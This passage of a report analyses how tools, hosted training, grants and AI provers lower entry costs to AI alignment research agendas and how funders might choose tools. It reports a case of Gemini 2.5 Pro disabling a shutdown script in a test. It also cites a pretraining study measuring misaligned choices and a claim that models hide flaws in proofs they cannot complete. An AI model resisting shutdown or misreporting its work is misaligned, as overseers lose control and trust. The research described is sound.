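| DNA kits and manuals | Skill and materials | Funding | Biologists from other parts of cancer research | Cancer research yes, cancer genes no | Fair: detailed interviews, no comparison field |
| Engineered mice | Access | Learning a new subject | Biologists new to those mice | Yes | Strong: a comparison group |
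| Kinect | Price and engineering | Seeing a use for it | Computer scientists from other subjects | No | Fair: a sudden launch, but the headline figure is too high |
| Chemical probes | Materials | A link to disease | Biologists studying obscure receptors | No | Fair: a correlation within one protein family |

Tools can draw newcomers even to small subjects, as TransformerLens, Kinect and the probes for obscure receptors did. In most of the successful cases, though, a newcomer with the tool could finish a whole project cheaply and tell whether it had worked.

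Three cases don't fit this pattern. Experiments on engineered mice stayed slow and expensive, yet use of the mice rose once DuPont's restrictions ended, because the biologists already had laboratories and lacked only permission. devinterp made a single estimate inexpensive to run, but hardly anyone outside its own circle used it. Pilot users of the German copy of NDIF had free access to a 70-billion-parameter model but mostly ran smaller ones.

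Roughly, a tool brings people into an agenda when it removes the last large cost they face. Cheap experiments are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For a biologist with a working laboratory, the last cost could be a licence. A student starting from nothing faces all five entry costs, and a single tool is likely to be enough only in agendas with cheap experiments.

### The costs a tool can't reach

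If a task takes up a share s of a project's time, a tool for that task can make the project at most 1/(1 − s) times faster. In the invented example from the first section, writing code took 60 of 80 days, so s is 0.75 and a perfect tool makes the project four times faster. If the code takes only 5 of the 80 days, s is about 0.06 and a perfect tool saves about 6% of the time.

Cheap experiments also make mistakes less expensive, which matters most to beginners. A student whose training run fails after 20 minutes can fix the bug and run it again, learning along the way. Few funders would let the same student learn by wasting a month of computing on a hundred graphics cards. The agendas where tools save the most are therefore also the ones where people can teach themselves.

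Some tools include a way to check the answer, such as the known score for the earliest activation patch or the scorers in an evaluation harness, but nobody has written a function that scores whether a definition of "goal" is the right one.

### A feature study, a pretraining study and a theorem

The next table gives the five entry costs for three projects. The figures marked with an asterisk are illustrative guesses, and the others come from published work.

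| Cost | Feature study on a small open model | Safety intervention during pretraining | Theorem about agents or goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Days* with public libraries or an agent | Weeks* on top of public training code | Little, unless the theorist formalises the proof by hand |
| Computing | Free in a browser; about $1 to train a small set of SAEs | About 20,000 H100-hours per model, or $40,000 at $2 an hour* | Under $2,000 for each problem solved in one set of ten, not counting failures |
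| Access | Free download | A new model for each variant, unless a public checkpoint will do | A strong AI model |
| Know-how | Weeks* of a course such as ARENA | Months*, mostly of running large jobs | Years* of mathematics |
| A question with a recognisable answer | Hours or days* to see whether changing the feature changes the output | Weeks*, with a test that may be too simple | Years*, and perhaps never |

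Most of the tools in this report make feature studies easy. In a feature study, a student picks a concept, finds a matching feature in Gemma Scope, strengthens it and reads what the model writes. A first result costs almost nothing, but improving the method itself costs more. Chanin estimated that properly evaluating one change to an SAE design would cost over $1,000.

The Anthropic researcher who led the company's circuit tracing paper gave a similar explanation in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview. Interpretability is easier to move into than most research because the models are public and some run on a MacBook. The field is also young, so a newcomer has far fewer abstractions to learn than in physics. The researcher added that having an idea is often not the hard part, and that the most productive people are very quick at finding the shortest way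 to check one.

### Paying for a pretraining run

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model behaves worse because it was trained on many stories and papers about AI systems behaving badly. They needed several models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on, and no such set existed.

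The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly. The team then gave each model scenarios with two options and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

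| Model | Scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is a large effect for a 1% change in the data. The test is crude, since picking the better of two written options is very different from behaving well over a long task. The team points out that models this small couldn't attempt such a task.

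Tice and colleagues credit EleutherAI, Zyphra, AI2 and Hugging Face with dramatically lowering the barrier to pretraining research. With free tools available, the team didn't have to write code for training across many machines or collect its own web text. It also started its ordinary-text model from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) released by another project, which avoided most of one training run.

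The remaining cost was computing, at about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 graphics cards per run. Three new runs come to 60,000 hours, or $120,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. The team got much of this computing time through Isambard, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. The team still couldn't afford to repeat runs with different random starting points, so it can't tell how much of the 2 to 4 point drop in its models' general test scores is due to chance. Training each of the four models three times would take 240,000 hours, or $480,000 at the same price.

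The project that released the checkpoint had similar limits. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from pretraining data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens partly for financial reasons, and its models can't compete with other open models of their size.

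Both projects make later work cheaper. Tice's team released its models, its 11 billion tokens of synthetic text and its test questions, so a student can now look for the internal difference between a model trained on text about well-behaved AI and one that wasn't. This feature study would cost about as much as any other.

The team also found a cheaper version of its own experiment. It took the finished ordinary-text model and trained it on only a billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, that takes about 36 H100-hours:

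20,000 × 1/550 ≈ 36

After the same post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant), the model given the short, cheap training run chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read the extra documents throughout pretraining. The short run was two percentage points worse but cost several hundred times less. However, finding this out required paying for the long run too, and the simple test may miss deeper effects of the early training.

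### Renting training by the token

Most researchers who want to change a model fine-tune one, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Hosting services now sell this by the token. One such service, Tinker from Thinking Machines, launched to selected users only in October 2025. It opened to everyone on 12 December, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The researcher writes the training procedure in Python on an ordinary computer. One command sends examples to the model and computes how its weights should change, and another makes the model write text. Thinking Machines runs the model on its own cluster, schedules the jobs and recovers from hardware failures. To switch from a small model to a very large one, the researcher changes the model's name in the code, much as with NDIF.

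Tinker can share one copy of a model among many customers because it never changes the model's own weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W alone and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are long, thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, Tinker's default, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Each customer trains a private B and A.

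Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists the rates as of autumn 2026. A small job of 50 million training tokens costs $22 on Qwen3-8B and $1,600 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Text that the model writes during testing or reinforcement learning costs extra.

These prices aren't low for small models. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that the same job on an 8-billion-parameter model costs under $5 on a rented graphics card. Huynh's employer rents out graphics cards, but the arithmetic is simple, and Huynh acknowledges that a researcher needs working training code first. Tinker is more useful for models too large to run at home. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, needs 2 TB of graphics memory at its usual precision, or at least 25 cards of 80 GB. On Tinker, 50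 million training tokens on Inkling cost about $280.

Safety researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models, according to Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. The full amount would cover about 2,270 of those small jobs on Qwen3-8B or 31 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The suggested topics include models that learn to cheat their reward, safeguards that survive later tampering, and whether small training runs can predict what happens in expensive ones. Progress on the last topic would help every compute-heavy agenda, because newcomers could do the small runs.

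LoRA limits what these services can replace. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and in reinforcement learning, provided the researcher applies it to all the main layers. It does worse when the data holds more information than LoRA's small matrices can store. The company sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in the favourable finding. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) found LoRA substantially worse than full fine-tuning at its usual low ranks, in tests on programming and mathematics.

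A cheap version of Tice's experiment can't pretrain a model from scratch, but a rough count suggests that the new data might fit in LoRA at rank 256, though not at the default rank of 32. In an 8-billion-parameter model, rank 256 trains about 700 million parameters and rank 32 about 88 million. The experiment used 500 million new tokens. If each token carries about one bit of information, which is only an order-of-magnitude guess, the data would exceed the default's capacity more than five times over.

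LoRA can also mislead researchers who study how training changes a model's internals. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave very different structure in the weights. A researcher looking for signs of misalignment inside a LoRA-trained model may therefore find effects of LoRA instead.

Hosting services also retire models. Redwood Research, one of Tinker's first users, used it to train Qwen3-32B on AI control tasks, which test ways of keeping a possibly untrustworthy model from doing harm. Tinker retired that model on 12 June 2026, along with all its Llama models. Qwen3-32B's weights are still public, so another group could repeat the work, but it would need its own hardware and would have to rewrite the training code.

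Hosted training, grants and free checkpoints have made a good deal of safety training affordable to a student. They don't cover pretraining at any substantial scale, the repeated runs needed to show which results are luck, or experiments on models as large as the ones companies sell. Public supercomputers can fill some of that gap for people who know how to apply successfully for computing time.

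### Cheap proofs and expensive definitions

Proving theorems used to be the least automated work in alignment, but AI has quickly changed that. On 1 August, Willison (2026) described ten proofs that OpenAI had obtained from an early version of its next major model. Mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each problem, at GPT-5.6 Sol prices.

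Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each solved problem costs up to $20,000, which is still cheap compared with a university theorist's annual salary.

OpenAI also published the results in Lean, a programming language in which users write out definitions, a statement and a proof, and the computer accepts the proof only if every step follows. A newcomer therefore doesn't need to find an expert willing to read forty pages. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post, insists on this kind of checking for theoretical results, because most current models play down or hide the flaws in a proof they can't complete.

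That post expects theoretical alignment to gain from AI faster than any other kind of alignment research. It predicts that theorists will soon have the equivalent of brilliant doctoral students on call, and that the bottleneck will then be posing good questions rather than solving them.

Whether it does depends on how many good questions are available. OpenAI's ten problems already had exact statements, in terms mathematicians had long agreed on. Alignment theory has few problems stated that exactly. In the forum discussion *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, one commenter argued that alignment may look like a mathematical problem but is more of a philosophical and conceptual one. The commenter, who had been away from the subject for a couple of years, also doubted that anyone could point newcomers to the parts that matter.

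A toy example shows why definitions are hard to get right. Suppose a theorist proposes that a system pursues the goal u if no other way of behaving would get a higher expected value of u. Write π for the way some particular system behaves, and define a goal to fit it:

u_π = 1 if every action so far is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise

The system always scores 1 on u_π, which is the maximum, so it pursues u_π. The same argument applies to any system, including a stone, which does nothing. "Every system pursues a goal" is therefore a theorem, and Lean would accept the proof, but the result is useless for telling a dangerous system from a stone.

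The theorist might respond by requiring the goal to have a shorter description than the behaviour, but nearly everything complicated would still count, because every system pursues the goal on which all outcomes are equally good, and that goal has a very short description. Ruling out that goal leaves others that are almost as empty. The theorist must also choose a language in which to measure the length of a description, and different choices give different answers about borderline systems.

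An AI prover helps with part of this. It could probably find the stone and the empty goal in minutes, whereas a student might build on the definition for weeks before finding them. Theorists can now try many definitions and discard the ones with trivial consequences, which gives them something like the quick experiments interpretability researchers have. This may be the most valuable use of provers in alignment.

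A definition that survives may still be wrong, because it has to match what people fear about real AI systems, and a prover can't check that. The theorist finds out by seeing whether the theorems apply to systems that someone builds and whether other researchers can use them, which takes years. Getting the definition right doesn't help the theorist's career either. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis describes an unwritten rule of the profession that "definitions are worth zero points".

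Proof tools could matter more if the useful theorems turn out to be long and messy. A statement about a real neural network might run to many pages, too long for a person to check by hand. Lean would then be the only reason to believe the proof, though someone would still have to read the statement and check that it said what they intended.

### Looking under the streetlight

If tools make some agendas much easier to pursue than others, researchers will drift towards the easier ones. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that such drift has already led the field badly astray, and compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

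Wentworth describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the visible evidence has been tampered with. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard but has made no progress, so she moves to another subject. Bob works on an easier problem, gets some small results, and continues with his funders' approval. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those matter. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could be the right ones, but doesn't believe they are.

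Tools strengthen this filter even if they don't affect which agenda newcomers choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 newcomers enter an easy agenda and 100 enter a hard one, and that each keeps their funding only by producing a visible result every year. The yearly chance of a result in the easy agenda is 30% without a tool and 70% with one. In the hard agenda it is 5% either way. After two years, 9 people remain in the easy agenda without the tool, or 49 with it, and probably nobody remains in the hard one.

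People who favour cheap agendas have good replies. A reviewer who returned to Wentworth's post a year later wrote that much of the supposed streetlighting was correctly prioritising tractable problems, and thought Wentworth was mostly complaining about other people's research taste. The charity evaluator GiveWell has defended a similar policy for foreign aid, saying it is fair to put less emphasis on programmes that need evaluation but can't get it, even if they address important problems, because the most important problem isn't always the one outsiders can help with.

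Quick feedback also exposes errors. Researchers could test sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets because each test took few resources, and within about two years of the first excitement about the method, the field had a fairly clear idea of its weaknesses. A mistaken definition of agency can last much longer because few people are able to show that it is wrong.

But feedback only corrects mistakes about whatever the researchers measure. SAE researchers spent a year improving reconstruction scores before they compared SAEs with a simple probe, which was just as easy to run. The most crowded part of interpretability was also far from useful. Sharkey and colleagues, most of them interpretability researchers, wrote in January 2025 that the field still had a long way to go on most of its practical goals. A question that is easy to measure will probably get an answer soon, but that doesn't make the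 answer more likely to matter, and a funder who assumes it does will keep paying Bob.

When work can't be scored quickly, funders can still support it by judging how someone works instead of what they have produced so far. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes this distinction for research by AI systems, and observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Funders might look at how a theorist responds to a counterexample, or whether they drop a definition when it fails. Judging that takes an experienced person's time, which software libraries don't reduce.

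The remaining argument for agendas that are easy to enter is that they train people who can later do harder things. The Anthropic researcher interviewed by Latent Space had seen colleagues who were good at testing ideas quickly do just as well after moving to a completely different area. Wentworth thinks the hard problems instead need roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc and, after trying to train people, doubts that anything replaces years of study. The reviewer who defended tractability says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of people entering through MATS. The clearest outside use of devinterp is slight evidence for Wentworth's view, since the team was mostly mathematicians.

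## Choosing which tool to build for a neglected direction

Tools help most in agendas where experiments are already cheap, so anyone who wants to help a neglected direction has to choose it deliberately. A funder with money for several tools, a laboratory with useful internal code, or an engineer with six free months may face this choice. A rough model helps them compare their options.

### Twenty entrants or four

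Suppose an agenda with n researchers produces value that depends on its importance I and the natural logarithm of n:

V = I × ln n

If each doubling of the effort in a field brings roughly the same benefit, the benefit one more researcher adds is roughly inversely proportional to the number already there, so the hundredth adds a tenth as much as the tenth did. The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* uses the same formula for money. Cotton-Barratt's essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gives a reason to expect this pattern. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a month each, ten that take two months, ten that take four, and so on. If the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit.

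Now take two tools, with invented numbers. Tool A brings 20 people into an agenda of 200, and tool B brings 4 into an agenda of 10. The gain from k entrants is

gain = I × ln((n + k)/n)

which is 0.095 × I for A and 0.336 × I for B. If the agendas are equally important, B is worth about 3.5 times as much with a fifth of the entrants. A wins only if its agenda is more than 3.5 times as important.

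Tool A also saves time for the 200 people already working on its agenda. In this model, though, making everyone on an agenda 5% more productive adds I × ln 1.05, or about 0.049 × I, whether the agenda has 10 people or 200, because a larger agenda has more hours to save but each hour saved adds less.

### Entrants who would have done other useful work

Some entrants give up useful work on other agendas. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 people in the field. If all 20 of A's entrants came from within the field, the other agendas would lose one person in twenty.

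Suppose each diverted entrant leaves an agenda with 50 people that is as important as B's. Each departure then causes a loss of about 1/50, or 0.02. The table shows the net gain.

| Share of entrants diverted | A, as important as B | A, five times as important | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.095 | 0.477 | 0.336 |
| 25% | −0.005 | 0.377 | 0.316 |
| 50% | −0.105 | 0.277 | 0.296 |
| 75% | −0.205 | 0.177 | 0.276 |
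| 100% | −0.305 | 0.077 | 0.256 |

If the two agendas are equally important, tool A does harm once about a quarter of its entrants are diverted, while tool B is worth having even if all four of its entrants are. If A's agenda is five times as important as B's, A is the better choice until the diverted share passes 44%, after which B is better.

A can also be the better choice. Suppose the agendas are equally important, A's entrants all come from outside alignment, and B's diverted entrants each leave a different agenda of ten researchers. Each departure reduces the value of the agenda left behind by ln(10/9), or about 0.105. With two of the four diverted, B is worth 0.126, more than A's 0.095. With three diverted, B is worth only 0.020. If all four leave the same agenda of ten, that agenda loses 0.511 and the field would have been better off without the tool.

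It is therefore worth finding out early where entrants are likely to come from. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for work on chosen topics. Getting them to change direction even slightly took a lot of money, and closeness to their earlier work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers studied grants, not tools, but a tool for a small agenda will probably also draw entrants from nearby agendas. A builder who wants to draw fewer people away from other alignment agendas should look for a neighbouring subject outside alignment, such as algebraic geometry for devinterp.

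### Very small agendas

The logarithmic model of returns is least reliable for small fields, such as neglected research directions. Cotton-Barratt warns that it can break down near the beginning or end of a field. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* reports that publications in 19th-century mathematics and physics followed the expected pattern except in each discipline's early phases.

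*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) compares the size of British university research groups with the marks their work received in a 2008 national assessment. In applied mathematics, quality rose with size up to a breakpoint of about 12.5 people and much more slowly after that. A group's total output is its quality times its size, so below the breakpoint each new member adds more than the one before. Kenna and Berche put the critical mass at half the breakpoint, or about 6 people in applied mathematics and 13 in physics. A new post does more good in a large group than in one below critical mass.

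The critical-mass finding comes from university groups, not research agendas, and strong groups may grow because they are strong. Pure mathematics, probably the closest subject to agent foundations, didn't fit the pattern. Still, the finding changes the advice. Suppose a builder could bring five people into agendas of three. Under logarithmic returns, adding one person to each of five agendas gains 5 × ln(4/3) ≈ 1.44, while adding all five to one agenda gains ln(8/3) ≈ 0.98. If critical mass is real, the second plan could be better, because it produces one agenda of eight people instead of five agendas of four that may not last.

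Oesterheld (2020) argues in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape, so one formula won't suit every agenda.

### Small for a good reason

A builder may not be able to tell whether an agenda is neglected or just unpromising. The forum post on neglectedness describes the extreme case, in which everyone shares the same values and information. People would then keep moving between agendas until one more person added the same amount everywhere, so importance per person (I/n) would be equal across agendas. The agenda of 200 people would be 20 times as important as the agenda of 10, and A would be worth 1.9 and B 0.34. Agendas with nobody in them would be empty because they were unpromising.

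Researchers aren't that well informed, but they don't choose directions at random. The post advises looking for causes that are small for reasons unrelated to their value, and difficulty of entry is such a reason. If a builder finds five people who wanted to work on a direction but gave up because the code took months, that is evidence that a tool would help, and that the head count reflects the difficulty of entry more than anyone's judgement of the subject. If the five gave up because they stopped believing in the problem, the builder should build something else.

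Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million for work in 21 areas of technical safety in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It warned that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant as a ranking of importance. It also steered undecided applicants away from three areas, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which are hard to judge. Those areas may well be neglected, but newcomers reading the list had good reason to choose others.

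### Four things to check before building

The first question is whether engineering, computing or access is the main obstacle. The simplest check is to finish one project without the tool and log the hours. Nanda gives similar advice in *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation*, part of the problem list he published alongside TransformerLens. He warns newcomers against building infrastructure to run an idea at scale when the idea may be fundamentally flawed, and tells them to begin with one concrete example. Google DeepMind's interpretability team likewise welcomes work on infrastructure and datasets "once issues are identified".

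The second consideration is whether the tool comes with doable questions. Nanda's list grades its problems from A to D. One A-grade problem is to trim a passage that activates a neuron to its essential part, and to see how often this works. Anyone with the library could start on it the same day. Open Philanthropy published a guide to its 21 areas with about a hundred example projects, though most came without a tool. A builder who can't write twenty such questions probably doesn't know the direction well enough to design software for it.

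The third is whether someone will maintain it. Suppose the public version takes 120 working days to build and 40 days a year to maintain, or 320 days over five years. If 14 researchers each start one project a year, that makes 70 projects. The shared library in the first section's example saved 57 days per project, which would come to almost 4,000 days here. With coding agents, the saving in that example fell to three days per project, which would come to 210 days. The tool would then be worth building only if agents also cut the builder's 320 days by more than a third.

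Maintaining a tool is poorly rewarded, even when the calculation favours it. Nanda, commenting on Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, called open tooling "really valuable for accelerating the work of people outside big orgs", yet the library relied on grants that lasted a few months. A much larger budget doesn't guarantee long-term maintenance either. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write mathematical models and computer-checked proofs, in a programme that ends in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who directs the programme, lists how to look after the toolkit once it ends, including maintenance, documentation and governance, as an open question.

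The last check is whether anyone can judge the results. If only ten people work on an agenda, they may be the only competent reviewers, and new entrants will need their time. Funders are short of judges too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and a tiny number of advisers able to vet the projects. It is a recruitment notice, so it may overstate the shortage. Shared tests can replace some of the judging. Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability benchmarks, sets of tasks that a good method should be able to solve, so that researchers could compare methods on equal terms.

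### Keeping users from all doing the same thing

A tool that opens a research direction can also crowd it a few years later, depending partly on the tool's design. The simplest safeguard is to include plain baselines, such as reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, and run them by default. Google DeepMind researchers used both to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script in a test where it solved maths problems and had been told it would be shut down. They read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, it always complied. A beginner with a new interpretability library might have spent months on the same question.

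Tool builders who want users have a reason to leave out a baseline that beats their own method, so a funder should make including baselines a condition of the grant.

It also helps if a tool supports rival methods. TransformerLens's hook points work with any method that reads or edits activations, while a set of feature dictionaries is mostly useful to methods that use dictionaries. In 2025 Open Philanthropy tried to correct for this by offering funding for ways of finding a model's features other than sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied approach.

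Negative results belong in the tool's documentation, where the next user will look. If ten groups each spend 15 days on the same idea and it doesn't work, nine of them waste a total of 135 days repeating the first group's finding.

Finally, the funder can set a date to review its support. Google DeepMind's team gives exploratory projects about two weeks to show promise and advises extending the limit only once. Tools need much longer, as the slow gains from opening access to the mice suggest, but without a fixed date, people may not think to stop. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a competition to fund teams that would train specialised AI to use the toolkit. General models had improved so fast that David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected to choose no winners. He still planned to finish the selection until a colleague suggested stopping at once.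 ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the competition into the toolkit.

If a review finds that most new users have settled on one method, the funder can keep paying for bug fixes and put the money for new features into a rival method, instead of closing the tool.

### Waiting for requests

Tools tend to follow demand because builders listen to their users. Larson announced a permanent user survey with TransformerLens 3.0 and wrote that priorities would shift with feedback. This is sensible for an established library, but people who stayed out of a research direction because it lacked a tool don't answer the library's surveys.

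Funders who wait for applications have the same problem. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a December 2025 post, Coefficient Giving says large gaps persist mainly because funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. One example is software that would let companies develop and run frontier models almost entirely on hardware that protects data while it is in use. To fill such gaps, the foundation defines a project itself, finds a suitable founder and persuades that person to take the money. It considers its past attempts a great success but says they take far more staff time. The US programme of tools for understudied proteins also started from a list of gaps rather than from requests.

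Laboratories can avoid this problem with less work because they have already built tools for their own needs. Nanda observed that labs often have excellent internal infrastructure but rarely publish it. As with devinterp, the remaining work is mostly documentation and support. An engineer working alone can't promise five years of upkeep, so they are usually better off adding what a neglected direction needs to a library that someone else maintains.

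### A study that could measure the effect

A simple count before and after a release would mislead, because an agenda of ten that grew at the field's estimated 21% a year would reach 14 or 15 people in two years, as many as with tool B, without any tool. A funder about to pay for feature dictionaries could do better by planning the comparison before the release:

1. List 20 open-weight models of similar size and age that have no dictionaries. Draw ten by lot and publish dictionaries only for those.
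2. Count the interpretability papers on all 20 models for two years before the release and two years after, and compute

effect = (after/before for the ten with dictionaries) / (after/before for the other ten)

3. Look up what each author published earlier, and record whether they came from outside alignment, from another agenda (and how large it was), or from the same one.
4. Ask people who download the files what they would otherwise have worked on.
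5. Check later how many entrants wrote a second paper, and how many of the results beat a simple baseline.

Steps 3 and 4 would supply the diverted share that the table above had to invent.

A study of this size could detect only a large effect. Suppose that without dictionaries each model would get five papers in the two years after its release, or 50 for each group. If dictionaries increase that by 30%, as access did for the mice, the counts would be 65 and 50. Chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 11, so a gap of 15 would be weak evidence of an effect. A doubling, to 100 papers against 50, would be clear evidence. To detect a 30% gain four times out of five, the study would need about 40 models in each group, which would give about 200 papers in the comparison group.

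The lottery also measures movement between models rather than entry into the agenda. To measure entry, a funder planning tools for six agendas could release them in random order, six months apart, and use the agendas still waiting as the comparison. Six is a small number, so the analysis would have to rely heavily on the authors' histories. Some researchers would object to a lottery that leaves out their model, but a funder who can afford only ten sets of dictionaries has to leave out the other ten models anyway.
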